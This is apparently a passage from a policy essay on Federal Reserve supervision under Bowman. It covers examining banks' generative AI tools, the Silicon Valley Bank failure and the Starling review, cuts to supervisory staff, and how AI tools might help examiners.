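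The gap is hard to reconcile with Bowman's view that supervisory expectations should not surprise banks. A cautious bank may respond by keeping the old paperwork in case an examiner asks for it, or by avoiding generative AI altogether, and Bowman wants neither. A few pages of worked examples would probably do more for innovation than leaving the gap unfilled.

### What examiners must now judge

A small-town bank might rent a language model that summarizes loan applications for its loan officers. An examiner could once have asked for a validation report and checked it against the guidance. Now the examiner has to work out what matters. Bowman's May speech suggests starting with whether the bank uses the AI for material tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it directly affects customers.

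The examiner might compare 30 summaries with the original files and find that three overstate the borrower's income. Suppose the bank has $40 million of capital and has made $60 million of loans with the help of these summaries. If 5 percent of those loans went bad and the bank recovered nothing, it would lose $3 million, a painful loss but not enough to make it fail. One examiner might therefore write a nonbinding observation. Another might issue a matter requiring attention because an error rate of one in ten will do far more damage once the bank uses the tool for every loan. Both could defend their decision under the operating principles.

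Bowman accepts that her approach demands "more sophisticated analysis and reasoned judgment" from examiners. The Fed has given them examples of how to apply the operating principles and plans to add more. Cases like this one would be good candidates. DefenseStorm, which sells cybersecurity services to banks, wrote on its blog that the Fed had committed to updating its guidance on information technology examinations by September 30, 2026, and to formalizing such training for generalist examiners. DefenseStorm is a weak source for this because it benefits when banks worry about examinations, but Bowman's remarks at the workshop, a day before that deadline, are consistent with the claim.

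Her reforms also make some of these judgments harder. She wants examination findings, and the rating of a bank's management, to rest on measurable factors. This protects banks from an examiner's whims, but there are few agreed measures for generative AI. An examiner who suspects that managers don't understand their new AI agent will need measurable evidence, such as the number of errors in a sample of its work or the time it takes to shut the agent off.

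The agencies will also examine some banks less often. In September they raised the asset limit for an 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, as a new law required, EconoTimes reported. A qualifying bank with $4 billion in assets could introduce an AI system, expand it to every branch and replace it between examinations.

The test of material financial risk has another weakness when many banks depend on one supplier. American Banker's *Less bank regulation, more pragmatism from the country's top bank regulator* described Bowman's aim as a system that can withstand bank failures rather than prevent them all. On that view, the Fed can tolerate a faulty AI tool at one small bank. But if 500 small banks rent the same tool, a fault that looks minor at each bank could still be a serious problem for the Fed.

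## Would AI tools and fewer staff make supervision better?

Bowman wants supervisors to spot risks sooner and examiners to use more judgment, yet she has planned to cut her division in Washington by about 30 percent. Whether AI could help depends partly on why supervision has failed before. Better software might have found dangers that supervisors missed because they lacked information, but it would have added much less when they saw the danger and did too little.

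### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly during the pandemic as venture capital firms and the companies they backed deposited large sums. The $250,000 federal insurance limit left 94 percent of its deposits uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when the Fed raised interest rates.

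Such a loss is larger the longer the bond has left to run. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its value if similar new bonds start to pay 4 percent, while a three-year bond loses only about 7 percent. A bank that holds either bond to the end gets all its money back, but it can't wait that long if its depositors want their cash now.

In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and said it needed more capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

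### Two findings from Bowman's review

Bowman called for an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank in June 2023, while still an ordinary Fed governor, and commissioned one after her promotion. She presented its first results in London on September 18, 2026, in a speech titled *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Bowman 2026). She said that by March 2022 supervisors "knew, or should have known" how exposed the bank was. The reviewers blamed a culture of risk aversion, in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Examiners were also unsure who had the authority to decide.

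The second interim report, published on November 30, gives a different account. EconoTimes reported from Bowman's testimony that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that it had failed to fix the bank's weaknesses. The reviewers attributed this to the division of responsibility between the Board and the Reserve Banks. They also found disagreement about the powers of Bowman's office. Of the four people who had held the post or done its work, three described its authority as executive and one as federated, which presumably means shared with the Reserve Banks.

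This bank received 54 matters requiring attention between 2019 and its failure, more than one would expect from frightened examiners. The content of those findings may explain why there were so many. Bowman said in her November 25 speech that none required the bank to shorten the maturities of its securities, EconoTimes reported. Supervisors criticized how the bank measured its interest rate risk but did not tell it to reduce that risk.

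An examiner takes little personal risk by asking for better measurement. Telling a bank to sell billions of dollars of bonds at a loss is much riskier, because if rates then fall, the bank will blame the examiner for the loss. A risk-averse culture could therefore produce a lot of activity without addressing the main problem. Clearer authority would help, since an examiner has less to fear when a named superior has to make the decision.

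Bowman has also described the timing in two ways. In October she said officials had known of the risks at least nine months before the failure, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). That means about June 2022 rather than March. Both dates could be right, because "should have known" is a weaker claim than "knew". The difference matters because the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, so the bank could have sold its long bonds at a much smaller loss that month than in June. By the end of the year, an order to sell might have led to the kind of announcement that later started the run.

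The Fed also had no Vice Chair for Supervision in March 2022. Randal Quarles had left the post the previous October, and Michael Barr did not take over until July. The vacancy makes the reviewers' account of confusion at the top more plausible.

### Starling and the earlier reviews

The reviewers work for Starling, a behavioral science firm that sells risk management software. Stephen Scott founded it in 2014. Its advisers include a former president of the New York Fed, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026). The press and the Fed call the firm by several names, including Starling Advisory Group and Starling Trust Sciences.

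Starling's first report assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, describes a Starling report based on interviews with 16 San Francisco Fed employees, some from a team set up in 2021 to oversee the bank. Scott told American Banker that he had spoken to several of the bank's independent directors, whose accounts he thought were missing from the earlier reviews. Several former Fed employees refused to take part.

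The findings may still change. Starling plans four reports, the last due in early 2027, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). The Fed did not release the full first report when Bowman announced its findings.

Starling's independence is in dispute. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Senator Elizabeth Warren, asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate the contract. She pointed out that Quarles, who led the loosening of rules before the failure, had chaired a recent Starling report on supervision. Starling has since cleared Quarles of responsibility. Bowman has a smaller connection to the firm. She wrote an article for its 2024 Compendium, according to Starling's website.

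Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, predicted in June that the review would support Bowman's shift toward financial risks. It did, but it would also have done so if Bowman were right. The Fed's records can confirm or refute the number and content of the 54 findings, but Starling's conclusions about culture depend more on whom it interviewed and how it interpreted their answers.

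The case for an outside review was reasonable. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told American Banker that the Fed's own report failed to mention that the bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank.

Barr oversaw that report, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks after the failure. The staff who did the review had not supervised the bank and had full access to the records. They concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had not made it fix known problems fast enough. They also blamed looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision.

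Five months later, the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) stressed that the bank's own management had pursued growth without adequate controls. In the law firm Davis Polk's reading (2023), the inspector general did not follow Barr in counting a less assertive culture among the root causes, but did count a failure to tailor supervision to the bank's main risks. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for "more timely escalation" of supervisory action.

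These reviews broadly agree that supervisors acted too slowly or too weakly. They disagree about why, and especially about the role of a 2018 law requiring the Fed to tailor its rules for large regional banks. Bowman says the tailoring mandate did not cause the delays in supervisory action. Warren says two of the three government reviews found that deregulation, which Bowman had voted for as a governor, contributed to the failure. Both could be right, because a looser rule can leave a bank with less cash when depositors run even if it doesn't delay supervisors.

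Neither Bowman nor Barr is a neutral judge, because she voted for the looser rules and he was in charge of supervision for the eight months before the bank failed.

### Where an AI tool could have helped

An AI tool would have been most useful in 2021, before rates rose. The bank's filings already showed rapid growth, large uninsured deposits and many long-term bonds. A program could have compared the bank with its peers, estimated its losses if rates rose by three percentage points, and put it near the top of a list of risky banks. Selling some of the bonds would have been fairly cheap then. This is the best argument that information mattered, even though supervisors later had plenty of it.

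AI might also have saved time on paperwork. In November 2021, supervisors were considering a lower governance rating for the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Federal Reserve Board staff let them delay the annual rating so that they could gather enough support for a downgrade. The examination that followed led to three urgent findings on May 31, 2022. Software that searched old reports and drafted the case might have shortened this process by weeks. But the findings concerned the board of directors, risk management and internal audit, so sending them sooner would not have changed the bank's bond holdings.

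A more useful program would compare each bank's largest financial risks with the open findings against it, then list any that no finding requires the bank to reduce. This wouldn't take very advanced AI. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk from rising interest rates should have appeared on the list, but someone would still have had to order the bank to act.

Bowman made a similar point in October, when she said that data analysis needed a clear route from information to judgment and action. The Fed has started to build one by requiring examination teams to send supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. But examiners who fear blame may not admit to being unsure. Software could partly make up for this by flagging banks whose risks are growing but whose examiners have reported no doubts.

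A tool that looked only for immediate financial losses could make supervision worse. One San Francisco Fed employee told Starling that the bank had "inadequate talent or expertise" among the staff responsible for checking its risks. McMurray notes that the bank also sold its protection against rising rates in 2022, when its managers believed rates were near their peak. A stronger risk department might have persuaded them to keep it. Bowman is right that the findings missed the central danger, but some of the governance problems they covered probably helped create it.

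### Can expertise grow while staff shrinks?

On October 30, 2025, Bowman told employees that the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation would shrink to roughly 350 staff by the end of 2026, from an authorized headcount of nearly 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Banking Dive saw the memo, and Reuters, in a story carried by Zawya, reported the same plan, citing an email to staff. Bowman hoped to rely mostly on normal departures, retirements and payments to people who agreed to leave. The Fed was already planning to cut its whole workforce by about 10 percent.

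Authorized headcount includes any vacant posts, so fewer than 150 people may leave. In September 2026, Once described the reduction of about 30 percent as a step Bowman had already taken but gave no headcount, so it is unclear whether the division has reached 350. A cut of 150 posts would be less than 4 percent of the Fed's whole supervisory staff, which Bowman put at about 4,000 people, apparently including the Reserve Banks' examiners.

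Bowman says she wants efficiency, and she has a decent argument based on Starling's findings. If decisions about Silicon Valley Bank stalled between Washington and San Francisco, requiring fewer people in Washington to agree could speed up future decisions. If examiners write fewer findings about paperwork, staff also have fewer of them to review.

Barr, who remains a governor, thinks the cuts will slow supervisors down. In a November 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), he warned of growing pressure to weaken supervision. He said the Fed had needed nearly a decade after the 2008 financial crisis to build up its capacity, which "is being gutted, practically overnight", according to Reg Report's *Fed’s Barr warns of ‘real dangers’ from weakened bank supervision* (2025). The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that Barr said in June 2026 that the Fed was doing fewer horizontal reviews, which examine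 the same subject at several banks. Such reviews are a good way to find out whether many banks depend on the same faulty AI model.

Others share Barr's concern. In Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*, former regulators warned that the job cuts might make the division less efficient. A letter to then-Fed chairman Jerome Powell, published on the Senate Banking Committee's website, also challenged the cuts and stressed the division's importance.

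The Fed is relying on voluntary departures to make the cuts, so employees decide who goes, and those whom private firms most want may well go first. The division could therefore lose more than 30 percent of its AI expertise. Buyouts alone would probably reduce that expertise, but it could still grow if the Fed hired specialists into some of the 350 remaining posts and trained the Reserve Banks' examiners, as Bowman says she wants to do.

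Bowman does not appear to have offered AI as a substitute for the staff who leave. Reports of her memo don't mention AI as a reason for the cuts, and her comments on supervisors' tools have been about faster information and emerging risks rather than headcount. Barr's objection to the cuts doesn't come from a lack of interest in AI. He said that *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) was his fourth speech in a year devoted exclusively to AI, though its subject was the financial system rather than examiners' tools.

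### Tools in use and measured gains

Supervisors already use AI. The Government Accountability Office reported in May 2025 that US financial regulators used it to identify risks, support research, and detect reporting errors and possible legal violations. The regulators said staff considered the output alongside other information and did not base decisions on it alone. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has built a program called Athena that searches and sorts supervisory documents. Another, Heimdall, reads the questionnaires that banks submit about candidates for senior posts.

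These examples show that supervisors find such tools worth building, but they are weak evidence that the tools make banks safer or that an agency could manage with fewer people. The Fed could measure any gain by giving two groups of examiners the same files from past examinations, letting only one group use the tool, and comparing how long each group takes and which problems it misses.

Silicon Valley Bank would be a poor choice for that experiment. Most current language models were trained on text about its failure, so they might identify the bank from its files and repeat the known outcome, which would look like a prediction. Files from obscure banks that got into trouble and recovered would make a fairer test, provided the Fed mixed them with files from healthy banks.

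A test of a program that flags troubled banks needs to include healthy banks, so that false alarms can be counted. Suppose 10 of the roughly 3,600 community banking organizations that the Fed supervises are heading for serious trouble. If a program caught nine of them but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the healthy ones, it would produce about 189 alerts, of which 180 would be false. If each alert took an examiner two days to check, checking them all would take one person about a year and a half.

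The Fed could easily check the false alarms to catch nine failing banks. The harder problem is that examiners who have checked 20 false alarms in a row may not look very carefully at the next alert.
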